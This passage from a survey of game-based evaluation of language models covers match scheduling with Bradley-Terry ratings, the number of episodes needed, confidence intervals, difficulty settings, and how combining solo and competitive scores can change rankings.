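Plomecka and colleagues therefore schedule matches in pairs, with the same seed and the seats swapped. In poker, if a model holds two aces on the twelfth hand of the first match, its opponent holds them on the twelfth hand of the second. If only one match of a pair has run, the other stays in the queue even when the program needs no more results for those two models.

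When Plomecka and colleagues treated each mirrored pair as a unit in the bootstrap, the intervals became 12% narrower in bargaining and 10% narrower in poker, because luck in one match partly cancels luck in the other.

### Choosing the next matches

Each game sets a target number of matches for every pair of models in each seating order. The target is 20 in most games, 40 in Four in a Row and bargaining, and 100 in poker. About every four minutes, a scheduling program fits a Bradley-Terry model to the game's results and lowers the target for pairs where it is already clear which model ranks higher.

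The fit works with θ, the natural logarithm of each strength. It also produces an uncertainty matrix C, which the program gets by inverting a matrix that records how quickly the fit worsens as the strengths change. Cᵢᵢ is the variance of model i's strength, and Cᵢⱼ measures how far the errors for i and j go together. The confidence that the fit has the two models in the right order is:

- V = Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ
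- q = Φ(|θᵢ − θⱼ| / √V)

Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a value, so q runs from 0.5, when the order of the two models is unknown, to 1, when it is certain. If two strengths differ by 0.5 (87 Elo points), each has a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is 0.01, then V is 0.06, the gap is 2.04 standard errors, and q is 0.979. Two models that have played many of the same opponents tend to have a larger covariance, which makes V smaller, so the program can determine their order with few matches between them.

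The new target is T × (1 − x³), rounded down, where x is 20 × (q − 0.95), limited to the range 0 to 1. In the example, x is 0.59, so a target of 20 falls to 15; at q = 0.99, it falls to 9. The target rises again if later results make the order less clear, and a new model starts with the full target against every opponent.

Playing every scheduled pair up to its limit would have taken 384,200 matches and $3.81 million. The scheduler used 147,015 matches and $1.44 million, 62% less of each. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 96% of their limit, and pairs at least 500 points apart used 16%. Poker accounted for 73% of the cost because one match lasts 100 hands.

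To check whether playing fewer matches hurt the ranking, Plomecka and colleagues replayed the scheduler on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 matches. The scheduler needed 1,462 matches on average. It ordered 1.1% of the pairs differently from the full tournament and found the same top five in all 200 replays. Spreading the same number of matches evenly ordered 2.1% of the pairs differently and found the same top five in 54.5% of replays.

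It did no better at estimating the ratings themselves, with a typical error of 36 Elo points against 34. It also picked the wrong leader more often, in 77.5% of replays against 47.0%, although the top two were only 6.7 points apart and even the full tournament did not separate them.

Simulations with up to 50 models gave similar savings, but they are weaker evidence because they generated game results from a Bradley-Terry model, which the scheduler also assumes. Games between real language models may not fit it as closely.

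### Cooperation as a contest between teams

In Word Association, which resembles the party game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate guesses which words on the board it refers to. In Coin Game, two players share a grid, and each has a preferred coin colour. They gain points by collecting coins of either player's preferred colour and lose points for collecting the other team's colours. They can't talk, so each has to infer from the other's moves which coins to leave alone.

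Each team consists of two copies of one model, and Plomecka and colleagues record a single win, draw or loss between the two models. This lets them rank cooperative games alongside chess, but the result doesn't measure how well either team cooperated in absolute terms. A team can still win when both cooperate badly, whereas OmniGameArena's factory score would be low for both. Neither measure shows how well a model plays with a different partner.

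The same reduction affects bargaining, where both players can gain from a deal and both get nothing without one. If the player with the more valuable share wins, a deal worth 9 to one player and 8 to the other counts the same as one worth 9 and 1. Refusing to agree would then earn a draw, which is better for a player's rating than accepting the smaller share of a good deal.

The scheduler also miscounted matches in the two team games. It compared every player on one team with every player on the other, so it counted each match as four results and stopped too early. In simulations of Word Association, correcting this reduced the savings from 79.6% to 69.2% and the share of supposedly settled pairs in the wrong order from 1.68% to 0.26%. The leaderboard's own fit counts each match once. Even if every pair in the team games had played to its limit, the ten-game saving would still have been 53%.

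### Testing how quickly a method finds the ranking

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* studies a broader version of the scheduling problem, in which an algorithm chooses a task as well as two agents in each round. It then receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking of all agents. The experimenters compare that ranking with the correct one after every round, so an algorithm that finds the order early has a lower average error.

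The error can focus on the top of the ranking. For the top three of eight agents, it is 5/7 times the share of the true top three that the method missed, plus 2/7 times the share of pairs among the true top three that the method put in the wrong order. A method that misses one of the three but puts all three in the correct order relative to each other has an error of 5/7 × 1/3, or about 0.24.

The paper describes 17 algorithms. The first tests used invented data, with eight agents and 50 tasks, so the true order was known. Each task's ranking of the agents was a partly shuffled version of the true one. The second tests used published results of eight players, including a human expert and a random player, on 57 Atari games. The table gives the average top-three error over 10,000 rounds for four of the algorithms.

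| Method | Invented data, tasks mostly agree | Invented data, tasks agree less | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.242 |
| Elo, refitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Proportional representation | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| Soft Condorcet Optimization | 0.012 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

The simplest method, averaging each agent's scores over randomly chosen tasks, did very well on the synthetic data. Proportional representation was fastest when agents' rankings varied more from task to task. That method focuses on a small group of tasks whose rankings together represent the rest.

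On Atari, averaging was the worst method, with about the same error as a method that misses one of the top three in every round. This is probably because one program scores far more than the others in some games, so rescaling to a range of 0 to 100 squeezes the others together near 0. Elo is unaffected because it ignores the size of a win.

Soft Condorcet Optimization treats each comparison on a task as a vote between two agents and looks for ratings whose order contradicts as few votes as possible. It led on Atari, but the reference ranking there was close to what the method is designed to find. Nobody knows the true order of the Atari players, so the experimenters used the ranking that disagreed least with the 57 separate game rankings.

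Elo was never the best of the four but did reasonably well everywhere, which makes it a sensible default. The results are less informative about how to choose agents, since most of the algorithms picked agents and tasks at random and differed only in how they turned scores into a ranking. The tests also included no language models or direct contests, so a "win" meant a higher score on the same task, as in PuzzlePlex's solo ratings.

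### Changing pools, absolute progress and cycles

A model's rating can shift when the pool of models changes, even if the model itself has not. Between the first Game Arena release, with 23 models, and the November release, with 39, GPT-5.5 fell from 310.6 to 283.6 and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 62.2 to 81.4. Plomecka and colleagues hold the average rating of 15 unchanged models at 165.5 so that new entrants can't shift the whole scale. The order of those 15 models changed much less than their ratings, with only two of the 105 pairs swapping places.

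Removing models can also do harm. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena had dropped many models without telling their makers, which made its rankings less reliable. Game Arena stopped scheduling six older models in October 2026 but kept using their results to fit the ratings. As a result, Gemini 4 Carbon has never played any of the six.

A rating also depends on how a model's matches are divided among its opponents. Plomecka and colleagues simulated removing each model and letting the scheduler add it back. The three strongest models ended up 61 to 71 points below their full ratings. The simulated scheduler quickly stopped scheduling one-sided matches for them, so close matches made up more of their record. A Bradley-Terry fit would correct for this if each model had one true strength, but strength varies from game to game.

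The objection that relative ratings can't show absolute progress is harder to answer, because no rating would change if every model improved equally. Keeping old models in the pool partly answers it, since they don't improve. Gemini 4 Carbon's rating implies that it would score about 82% against an opponent with the average rating of the 15 unchanged models, which is evidence that the field has advanced. The method stops working once new models beat the old ones nearly every time, and it can't show whether any model plays chess well by human standards.

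An old model is a fixed point of comparison only if its harness also stays the same. Eight models re-entered Game Arena with an updated harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 45.6 to 146.9 without any change to the model. Plomecka and colleagues treat a model with a changed harness as a new entry, which keeps the two results separate.

The last objection is that a single rating per player puts players in one order even when their results are non-transitive. If C had beaten A 24–6 in the three-player example and the other two results had stayed the same, the best fit would put C first, B second and A last. It would give A a 46% chance against B, although A had won 20 of their 30 games, and it would favour C over B, although B had won more of their games.

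Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. Besides the combined rating, they publish separate ratings for each game and skill profiles that weight a model's results by the raters' scores for each game. These help when the order of two models changes from game to game. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than four points apart in the first release, but Opus won 54 matches to Sol's 13, with one draw, across checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action. Sol won all eight chess matches and beat Opus 118–82 in poker. A cycle within one game, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, appears only in the head-to-head results.

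The skill profiles also average over games, so they can hide a failure in one game as thoroughly as the combined rating does. Gemini 4 Carbon is at or near the top on all six skills, including spatial reasoning, which the raters scored 4 out of 5 for Dots and Boxes.

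## How many episodes to run and how difficulty is set

The suites described so far vary widely in how many times an agent plays each game. The table gives the number of episodes used for one agent's result.

| Suite | Episodes per game |
|---|---|
| SmartPlay | 10 to 100 |
| LMRL Gym (chess only) | 1,000 full games and 645 endgames |
| BALROG | 5 in NetHack, 125 in BabyAI |
| Agentick | 100 per task, 25 at each level |
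| ARC-AGI-3 | 1 |
| Orak | 3 to 24, plus 1 or 3 matches per pair of models in two games |
| XiangqiBench | 357, 3 from each position |
| OmniGameArena | 5, or 10 per pair of agents in contests |
| PuzzlePlex | 20 per solo puzzle and 20 per pair of entrants, half at each level |
| Game Arena's ten games | At most 40 per pair of models in most games, 200 in poker |

### What a success rate can establish

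Suppose an agent would succeed in a share p of its episodes if it played forever. Its success rate over n independent episodes will differ from p by chance, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an agent's true win rate is 50%, the standard error of its measured win rate is 22 percentage points with 5 episodes, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. The measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true rate 95% of the time, so over 25 episodes this agent could plausibly win anywhere from 30% to 70% of its games.

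The formula fails when an agent wins every episode, because putting p = 1 into it gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by including every true rate that could plausibly have produced the result. With five wins in five, the lowest such rate lies 1.96 standard errors below 1:

1 − p = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 5)

Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p = 0.768p, so p is about 0.57. An agent with a true win rate of 0.57 would win all five episodes about 6% of the time.

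Comparing two agents takes many more episodes, because both results vary. The usual approximation for the number each agent needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses an approximation of this kind. To tell a 50% agent from a 60% agent, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 episodes each. With 25 episodes each, the test would detect that difference only about 11% of the time. Larger gaps take far fewer episodes, about 91 each to tell 50% from 70% and about 17 each to tell 50% from 90%.

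### GVGAI-LLM: five episodes per level

In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) adapted 118 small arcade games for language models, drawing each scene in text characters. They ran nine models on six of the games. Each game had five levels, and each model played every level five times, for 25 episodes per game. The table shows win rates for four of the models and for olets, a search program that won an earlier competition on these games.

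| Agent | Aliens | Zelda | Escape | Sokoban | RealSokoban | Boulderdash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 76% | 96% | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 80% | 72% | 44% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R3.2 | 28% | 64% | 60% | 56% | 24% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| olets | 100% | 76% | 68% | 24% | 0% | 56% |

In Escape, the Wilson interval runs from 80% to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 27% to 63% for o3-mini, so Gemini is clearly better. In Zelda, the intervals of the top three models overlap heavily, so their order could be due to chance.

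Li, Lin and colleagues also used Fisher's exact test to compare pairs of models on each level. With five episodes per model, the most lopsided result is five wins against none. If the two models were equally good, any five of the ten episodes would be equally likely to be the wins. There are 252 ways to choose five episodes from ten, and two of them give every win to one model, so the probability of such a split is 2/252, or about 0.008.

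That would be convincing for a single comparison, but Li, Lin and colleagues made 697, so some could look significant by chance even if all the models were equally good. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the results by p-value and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k / 697. For a p-value of 0.008 to pass, at least 111 of the 697 comparisons would have to be complete splits. The next most lopsided results, such as five wins against one, have a p-value of 0.048 and would almost never pass. No pair of models remained significantly different after the correction.

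This does not mean that the models were equally good. Testing each level separately discarded most of the evidence, as another result from the study shows. Six of the models also played with a harness that added a history of earlier turns. Li, Lin and colleagues found no significant effect of history in 55 comparisons on single levels, and took this as a sign that spatial reasoning limits the models more than memory does. But in Aliens, Llama 3.2 90B won none of 25 episodes without the history and 13 of 25 with it. A Fisher test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.00003, or about 0.001 after multiplying by 36, the number of combinations of model and game. History seems to have helped that model a great deal, at least on those five levels.

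### Instances, sampling and opponents

An agent's results vary because some instances of a game are harder than others and because the model may choose different moves on the same instance. In competitive games, results also depend on which opponent the agent faces and how that opponent happens to play.

Repeating an instance reduces only the variation in the model's play. If an agent plays L instances R times each, the variance of its average score, which is the square of the standard error, is:

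variance = B / L + W / (L × R)

B is the variance between the agent's true success rates on different instances, and W is the average variance between repeats of one instance. More repeats shrink only the second term.

Outcomes often vary more between worlds than between repeated attempts at the same world. In *Unsatz* (2026), which tests scientific discovery rather than games, two agents each attempted 80 worlds three times. They succeeded in 70% of later attempts at worlds they had solved the first time, but in only 6% of later attempts at worlds they had first failed. About two-thirds of the variance in outcomes came from differences between worlds.

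If the same proportion held for mazes and an agent solved half of them, playing 25 different mazes once each would give a standard error of 0.10. Playing five mazes five times each would give 0.19, only slightly less than the 0.22 from playing those five mazes once. GVGAI-LLM's 25 episodes per game come from only five layouts, so its Wilson intervals are too narrow for conclusions about a game's levels in general. For example, Llama 3.1 405B won 2 of its 25 episodes of Aliens, both on the same level.

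Evaluations of language models often seem to understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary because of the model's own choices by running several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. One agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. The standard error formula gives 2.1 points for 500 tasks at that success rate, because it also includes variation from the choice of tasks. The agent's own randomness therefore accounts for about a quarter of that variance.

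Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output repeatable, did not remove this randomness. Servers process requests in changing batches, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. In one case, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched a whole directory and solved it. Games probably magnify such differences too, because one changed move leads to different positions for the rest of the episode.

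Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of two percentage points on their benchmark takes about nine full runs per agent, and detecting a gain of one point takes 36.

The formula also applies to competitive games, with opponents in place of instances. Suppose a model wins half its games overall, but its win rate varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 20 games against each of five opponents, the standard error of its average is 0.14, compared with 0.05 for 100 independent games. Five games against each of 20 opponents would reduce it to 0.08. Variation between opponents matters here only if the result is meant to hold for other opponents.

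*M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests social behaviour in games where the players' interests partly conflict, runs 50 episodes for each pairing of model and opponent. The ranking after 30 episodes had a correlation above 0.95 with the final one. This slightly overstates how stable the ranking is, because those 30 episodes are part of the 50. It also doesn't show whether different opponents would produce the same ranking.

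### Getting more from the same number of episodes

The easiest improvement is to give every agent the same instances. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 mazes and agent B solves 60. If they played different mazes, the p-value is about 0.16, which is weak evidence of a difference. Now suppose they played the same mazes, and B solved 15 that A missed while A solved five that B missed. The other 80 mazes had the same outcome for both, so they don't help show which agent is better. If the agents were equally good, each of the 20 remaining mazes would be a coin flip, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 in either direction would occur only 4% of the time.

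*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison for language models in general. Pairing helps more when the agents tend to find the same instances hard, and it doesn't help if their successes are unrelated. The mirrored matches in Game Arena use the same idea to reduce the effect of luck in poker hands.

Averaging over many games also reduces the error. Agentick runs 25 episodes per task and level, so each success rate has a standard error of up to 0.10, but the average over all 3,700 episodes has a standard error below 0.01. The episodes therefore support the overall ranking much better than they support claims about single tasks.

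Uneven episode counts skew such an average unless designers correct for them, as Game Arena does. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) describes a suite of 14 dialogue games with 10 to 50 episodes each, 400 in total, so the largest game has five times the weight of the smallest. The suite also leaves out Wordle in Chinese, which raises the Chinese scores by two to six points because every model plays Wordle badly.

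Designers can also run more episodes of the games whose outcomes vary most. Suppose a suite averages the win rates from two games, and an agent wins 50% of one and 2% of the other. With 25 episodes of each, the standard error of the average is 0.052. With 39 episodes of the first game and 11 of the second, it is 0.045. An even split would need about 66 episodes in total, rather than 50, to reach the same standard error. Game Arena's higher match limit for poker follows the same principle.

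### The settings that make a game harder

Designers can make puzzles, mazes and contests harder in different ways:

| Game | Setting | What it changes | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Size | Length of the solution and number of possible positions | Puzzles of the same size can differ greatly |
| Maze | Size | Length of the route | Random wandering also becomes much less successful |
| Maze | Visibility | Whether the agent has to explore and remember | Even a perfect player needs more steps |
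| Maze | Step limit | How much exploration and error the agent can afford | A tight limit can make the maze impossible |
| Contest | Opponent strength | How many mistakes the agent can afford | A bot's "hard" setting means something different in every game |
| Contest | Starting position | Which side has the advantage and how long a win takes | Both sides need a turn with the advantage, or the agent needs a position it can win |

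The difficulty of Tower of Hanoi depends on both the number of disks and the step limit. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. SmartPlay uses three disks, which take at least seven moves, so its limit of 30 steps leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Four disks would take at least 15 moves, and five would take at least 31, which is impossible under the same limit.

Grid size alone can be a poor guide to difficulty. GVGAI-LLM has two versions of Sokoban with the same rules and similar grid sizes, one with levels generated by a program and the other, RealSokoban, with levels designed by people. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of episodes on the generated levels and 4% on the hand-made ones, which need longer plans and have more moves that the player can't undo. *lmgame-Bench* treats fault tolerance as a separate kind of difficulty, with three grades that range from games in which one wrong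 move is fatal to games in which the player can recover from many mistakes.

A maze's size and step limit also determine how well an agent does by wandering. An agent that steps forward or back at random needs about L² moves to reach the end of a straight corridor L squares long. With a limit of 200 moves, it would reach the end about 90% of the time in a 10-square corridor and about 30% of the time in a 20-square one.

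An agent that can't see most of the maze needs a higher move limit. In a maze without loops, it may have to walk nearly every corridor twice, so even a perfect player could fail under a limit based on the shortest route. Hiding information can also make a game harder without changing its layout, as in the version of LMRL Gym's maze that leaves out the agent's location.

In competitive games, designers can set difficulty by strengthening a fixed opponent step by step, as in Orak's Street Fighter III, or by varying the starting position, as XiangqiBench does with checkmates of different lengths. When two language models play each other, a harder board may not change the win rate, as in PuzzlePlex.

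### Floors and ceilings

A test can't distinguish between agents when it is so hard that nearly all of them score at the bottom (a floor effect) or so easy that nearly all score at the top (a ceiling effect).

Boulderdash is the clearest example in GVGAI-LLM of a game too hard to separate the models. None of the nine models won any of its 25 episodes, so each has a Wilson interval from 0% to 13%. That is too wide to distinguish a model that would win 10% of games from one that would win none. Lowering the upper bound to 1% for a model would take about 380 straight losses. The search program olets won 56% of its Boulderdash episodes, so the game is winnable. Aliens was too easy for olets and two other search programs, which all won every episode.

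Comparing agents also takes many more episodes when both score near the floor. If B's odds of solving any level are three times A's, detecting the difference takes about 51 episodes per agent on a medium level, where A solves 37% and B 63%, but about 800 on a hard level, where A solves 1% and B 2.9%. The hard level still needs few episodes if the aim is only to estimate a suite's average, because neither 1% nor 2.9% changes the average much.

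Testing games on a weak model can mislead designers about their difficulty, as GVGAI-LLM shows. Li, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's results on all 118 games to pick six that covered different levels of difficulty, but its published win rate was 0% on all six. The games turned out to differ a lot in difficulty, which those win rates couldn't show. Gemini 3 Flash won nearly every episode of Escape and none of Boulderdash.

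The first test also used only two runs per level. It recorded no wins on 477 of 540 levels, but a model that wins a level 30% of the time would lose both runs 49% of the time.

Li, Lin and colleagues also label games from "very easy" to "unbeaten". Their formula gives 60% of the weight to the agents' win rate and 20% each to their reward and step efficiency. These labels depend on which agents were tested, so a game can get an easier label when stronger models are added. Labels set by designers avoid this problem but still need to be checked against results. Agentick's success rates by level make that check possible.

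A harness can also raise agents' scores above the level of random play. In lmgame-Bench, 40% of runs did no better than random play when models received only the game. With extra software that listed object positions and kept a memory of past moves, 86.7% of runs beat random play, and the differences between models became clearer. The test then measures how well a model plays with that help, which may not be what it was meant to measure. By contrast, the Provider Adapter created a ceiling for the best models on ARC-AGI-3.

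### GameWorld: progress beside completion

Partial credit is another way to raise agents off the floor. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, give an agent 100 actions for each of the suite's 170 tasks and calculate its progress as:

progress = (best score reached − starting score) / (target score − starting score)

The result stays between 0 and 1. Suppose a task asks for ten coins, and the agent collects seven before it dies. The game restarts, and if the agent collects only three coins in its remaining actions, its progress is still 0.7 because the best result counts. Keeping the best result prevents one early mistake from ruining the score, but it also gives more attempts to an agent that dies quickly.

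Measuring progress is most useful in the simulation games, such as one where the player runs a shop. Seven of the 18 agents completed none of the 20 simulation tasks, so they tie on completion rate, but their progress ranged from 1.7% to 10.0%.

In the running games, though, all 18 agents had similar progress scores, between 49.0% and 55.6%, probably because the character in many of these games keeps running by itself. Unlike Agentick's, GameWorld's main results include no random player, so it is hard to tell how much progress an agent would make by doing almost nothing.

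Ouyang and colleagues gave their human players the same limit of 100 actions on GameWorld. One player who had practised beforehand completed only 77.1% of the tasks, so a perfect score requires more than competent play.

They also repeated the whole benchmark ten times with two open models, each under two ways of controlling the game. The standard deviation between repeats was 0.5 to 1.1 points for progress and 0.7 to 1.4 for completion. The top two agents in the main results, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were 1.3 points apart on progress and completed 36 and 35 tasks, so their order could easily change in a repeat.

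Results vary little between repeats partly because every repeat uses the same tasks. For 170 tasks and a completion rate of about 13%, the standard error formula gives 2.5 to 2.6 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty about how these models would do on similar tasks therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the benchmark on the same tasks cannot measure it.

### Learn2Play Bench: more attempts at the hardest games

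*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) describes 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king and has to learn his tastes from which ones he accepts or refuses. Agents play each game several times in a row and can use what they learned in earlier episodes.

Li, Qiu and colleagues ran a pilot with several agents and marked the five hardest games as challenge games. Agents get ten episodes of each challenge game and five of each normal game. In the overall score, a challenge game has weight 3 and a normal game has weight 1, so the five challenge games together count as much as the 15 normal games.

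Unlike the repeats in other suites, the extra episodes give the agent more time to learn, which makes a game easier. Each episode also depends on the earlier ones, so the independent unit is a trial, a whole series of five or ten episodes that starts without any memory of other trials. Each agent plays three trials per game, for 375 scored episodes in all.

Max, one of the main measures, is the best episode score in each trial, averaged over the three trials. The best score tends to rise with the number of episodes even if the agent learns nothing. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a game in each episode would solve it at least once in 67% of five-episode trials and 89% of ten-episode trials. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 over all episodes but had a Max of 54.7, even though it kept no memory between episodes.

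Selection also inflates the best human score. Li, Qiu and colleagues report a Max of 84.3 for the best human player, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the top model in the main comparison. They picked the best of 21 to 30 people separately for each game, but averaged the model's score over three trials. The average person scored 43.6.

GPT-6 Astra came second to Claude Opus 5.5 among the models with a Max of 76.2. The published standard deviations, 2.7 for Opus and 5.5 for Astra, measure variation within a single set of trials. With three trials per model, the standard error of the gap is √(2.7²/3 + 5.5²/3), or 3.5 points. The 3.9-point gap is therefore too small to show which model is better.

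Every agent plays the same fixed seed of each game, so the published variation doesn't include how results would change with different seeds.

Li, Qiu and colleagues normalise each score by dividing it by the best possible result or their closest approximation to it. They mark how well they know each of these references:

| Reference | Games | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact:** a proof or a solver program supports it | 14 | 18 of 30 |
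| **Partial:** a proved value, but possibly not the best one | 2 | 2 of 30 |
| **Estimated:** a search for good play or a cap on the score | 4 | 10 of 30 |

Only four games have estimated references, but three are challenge games, so they carry a third of the weight. DreamGarden, a game about the delayed effects of changes to an ecosystem, has an estimated reference of 6,300. An agent that scores 3,150 gets 50. If the best possible score were 5,000, the agent should get 63, and its overall score would rise by 1.3 points.

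An error in a game's reference score rescales every agent's score in that game by the same factor. This leaves their order within the game unchanged, but it can change their overall order because a lead in that game then counts for more or less. Designers are least likely to know the best possible score for the hardest games, so giving those games extra weight makes the total depend more on estimates.

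## Combining solo and competitive results in one score

The method of combining results can decide which agent comes first. In a small invented suite, three agents, A, B and C, attempt puzzles and mazes and play duels against one another. The puzzle and maze scores are normalised from 0 to 1. B beats A in 65% of duels, C beats A in 55% and B beats C in 55%. An agent's duel score is its average win rate against the other two.

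| Agent | Puzzle | Maze | Duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

### Two totals with different winners

The plain average of the three columns is 0.567 for A, 0.517 for B and 0.450 for C, so A comes first.

Now suppose the designers treat each solo comparison as a match. On the puzzle, A outscores both rivals and gets 1, B outscores one and gets 0.5, and C gets 0. The duel column doesn't change.

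| Agent | Puzzle | Maze | Duel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.467 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.700 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.333 |

B now leads by a wide margin, although the agents have played no new games. The plain average keeps the size of the gaps between agents. A leads B by 0.45 on the puzzle but trails by 0.10 on the maze and 0.20 in the duels, so A is ahead by 0.15 in total, or 0.05 on average. The match version keeps only the order of finish in the solo games. A's 0.45 lead on the puzzle counts as 0.50, while its 0.10 deficit on the maze counts as 1.00, the largest gap possible, because C finished between A and B there.

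The plain average measures how much of the available score an agent collects in a typical game, while the match total measures how often it finishes ahead of a rival. A similar difference explains why PuzzlePlex's two rankings have different entrants in first place.

Score margins are only as reliable as the scale used to compute them. If a harder high reference had halved the three puzzle scores to 0.45, 0.225 and 0.20, B would have led the plain average by 0.442 to 0.417. The match total would have stayed the same, because halving the puzzle scores doesn't change their order.

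### A weak newcomer raises everyone's score

Now a fourth agent, D, joins the suite and loses every duel. The duel averages of the other three rise:

| Agent | Duel score before D | Duel score after D | Plain average before D | Plain average after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.517 | 0.561 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.450 | 0.506 |

A, B and C play no better than before, and their puzzle and maze scores are the same, so anyone who compared the new totals with last month's would wrongly conclude that the three had improved.

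Adding D also reduces the duels' effect on the overall score. B's duel lead over A shrinks from 0.20 to 0.133, so A's overall lead grows from 0.05 to 0.072. With nine copies of D in the pool, B's duel lead would be only 0.036, and the solo games would almost entirely decide the ranking.

A new agent can also change which agent ranks first. Suppose that, instead of D, an agent joins that always beats A by exploiting one of A's habits and always loses to B and C. A's duel average falls to 0.267 and its total to 0.522, below B's 0.561, so A loses first place although its play has not changed.

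### Fixed reference opponents

The simplest fix is to replace the duels with games against one fixed program. If A wins 45% of these games, B 55% and C 60%, their plain averages are 0.583, 0.500 and 0.483, and adding D changes none of them. This is how Agentick can score a chase on the same scale as a maze.

The method assumes that the chosen program fairly represents the opponents that matter. In this example, C does better than B against the program, although B wins 55% of the games between them. The total therefore reflects how well an agent does against this program, and it can mislead anyone who wants to know which agent would win a match between the two. A badly matched opponent also leaves the duels with little effect on the ranking. If the program were so strong that each of the three agents won less than 5% of its games, the duel column would change the gap between any two totals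 by less than 0.017.

*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used fixed opponents for six strategy games, including StarCraft II, Diplomacy and Stratego. Each model played ten matches per scenario against either a game's built-in program or the language model GPT-4o-mini. A drawback of using a language model as a fixed opponent is that the company that runs it can change or withdraw it, whereas anyone can keep a copy of a program.

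Several references of different strengths reduce the risk of a bad match. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) has language models play ten strategy board games, among them Splendor and Carcassonne, and adds three players that are not language models:

- **Random** picks any legal move.
- **Heuristic** scores moves by fixed rules written for each game, and picks at random a tenth of the time.
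- **Tree search** tries out up to 1,024 continuations before each move.

The three references, Random, Heuristic and tree search, each played six three-player matches per game against two language models, with the same opponents, seeds and seats. On the arena's percentage score, Random averaged 0.8%, Heuristic 10.0% and tree search 44.6%. The experimenters kept these matches out of the main ratings, so the results could not change any model's position.

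Results like these could set the two ends of a normalised scale for a contest. With random play at 0 and tree search at 1, an agent that scored 22.7% against the same opponents would get (22.7 − 0.8) / (44.6 − 0.8) = 0.5. This score could be listed beside a maze score, though it would hold only for that set of opponents. The tree search also has a limit of 30 seconds per move, so it could play worse on a slower computer.

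### Weighting a mixture of opponents

An average over rivals is already a weighted mixture of opponents, in which every rival has the same weight. *M3-BENCH*, the suite of games with partly conflicting interests, makes the weights explicit:

task score = Σₒ π(o) × (average score over the episodes against opponent o)

Here π(o) is the weight on opponent type o. The weights add up to 1 and are equal by default. The opponent types include simple scripts as well as language models.

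The weights can decide which way of playing looks best. One of the suite's games is the Prisoner's Dilemma over ten rounds. Each round, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Consider two scripted opponents, one that always defects and one called Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The points for the two simplest ways of playing are:

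| Agent's play | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against the script that always defects | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 12 |

With equal weights, cooperation is better. If the designers add a second script that always defects and again weight every type equally, the averages become 10 for cooperation and 11.3 for defection. The better policy therefore depends on how many scripts the designers happen to write. Cooperation is better only if Tit-for-Tat has more than 38% of the weight.

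In the invented suite, the designers could freeze A, B and C as the opponents and give each a third of the weight, counting an agent's match against its own copy as even. The duel scores become 0.433, 0.567 and 0.500. D can join and play the same three opponents without changing these scores, because D has no weight. Every agent also faces the same opponents, whereas in the original average A faced B and C while B faced A and C.

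A mixture of opponents measures how well an agent does against a stated population. It assumes that the designers know which opponents matter and how often an agent will meet them. It can also hide a serious weakness, since an agent that always beats nine opponents and always loses to the tenth scores 0.9. Once every new agent beats the frozen opponents, the designers have to replace them, and new scores are no longer comparable with old ones.

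### Turning solo scores into matches

Some designers instead turn solo results into matches, as PuzzlePlex does and as in the second total above. This method needs no common scale, but it counts every win equally, however narrow. It shows which agent usually finishes ahead of the others in the pool.

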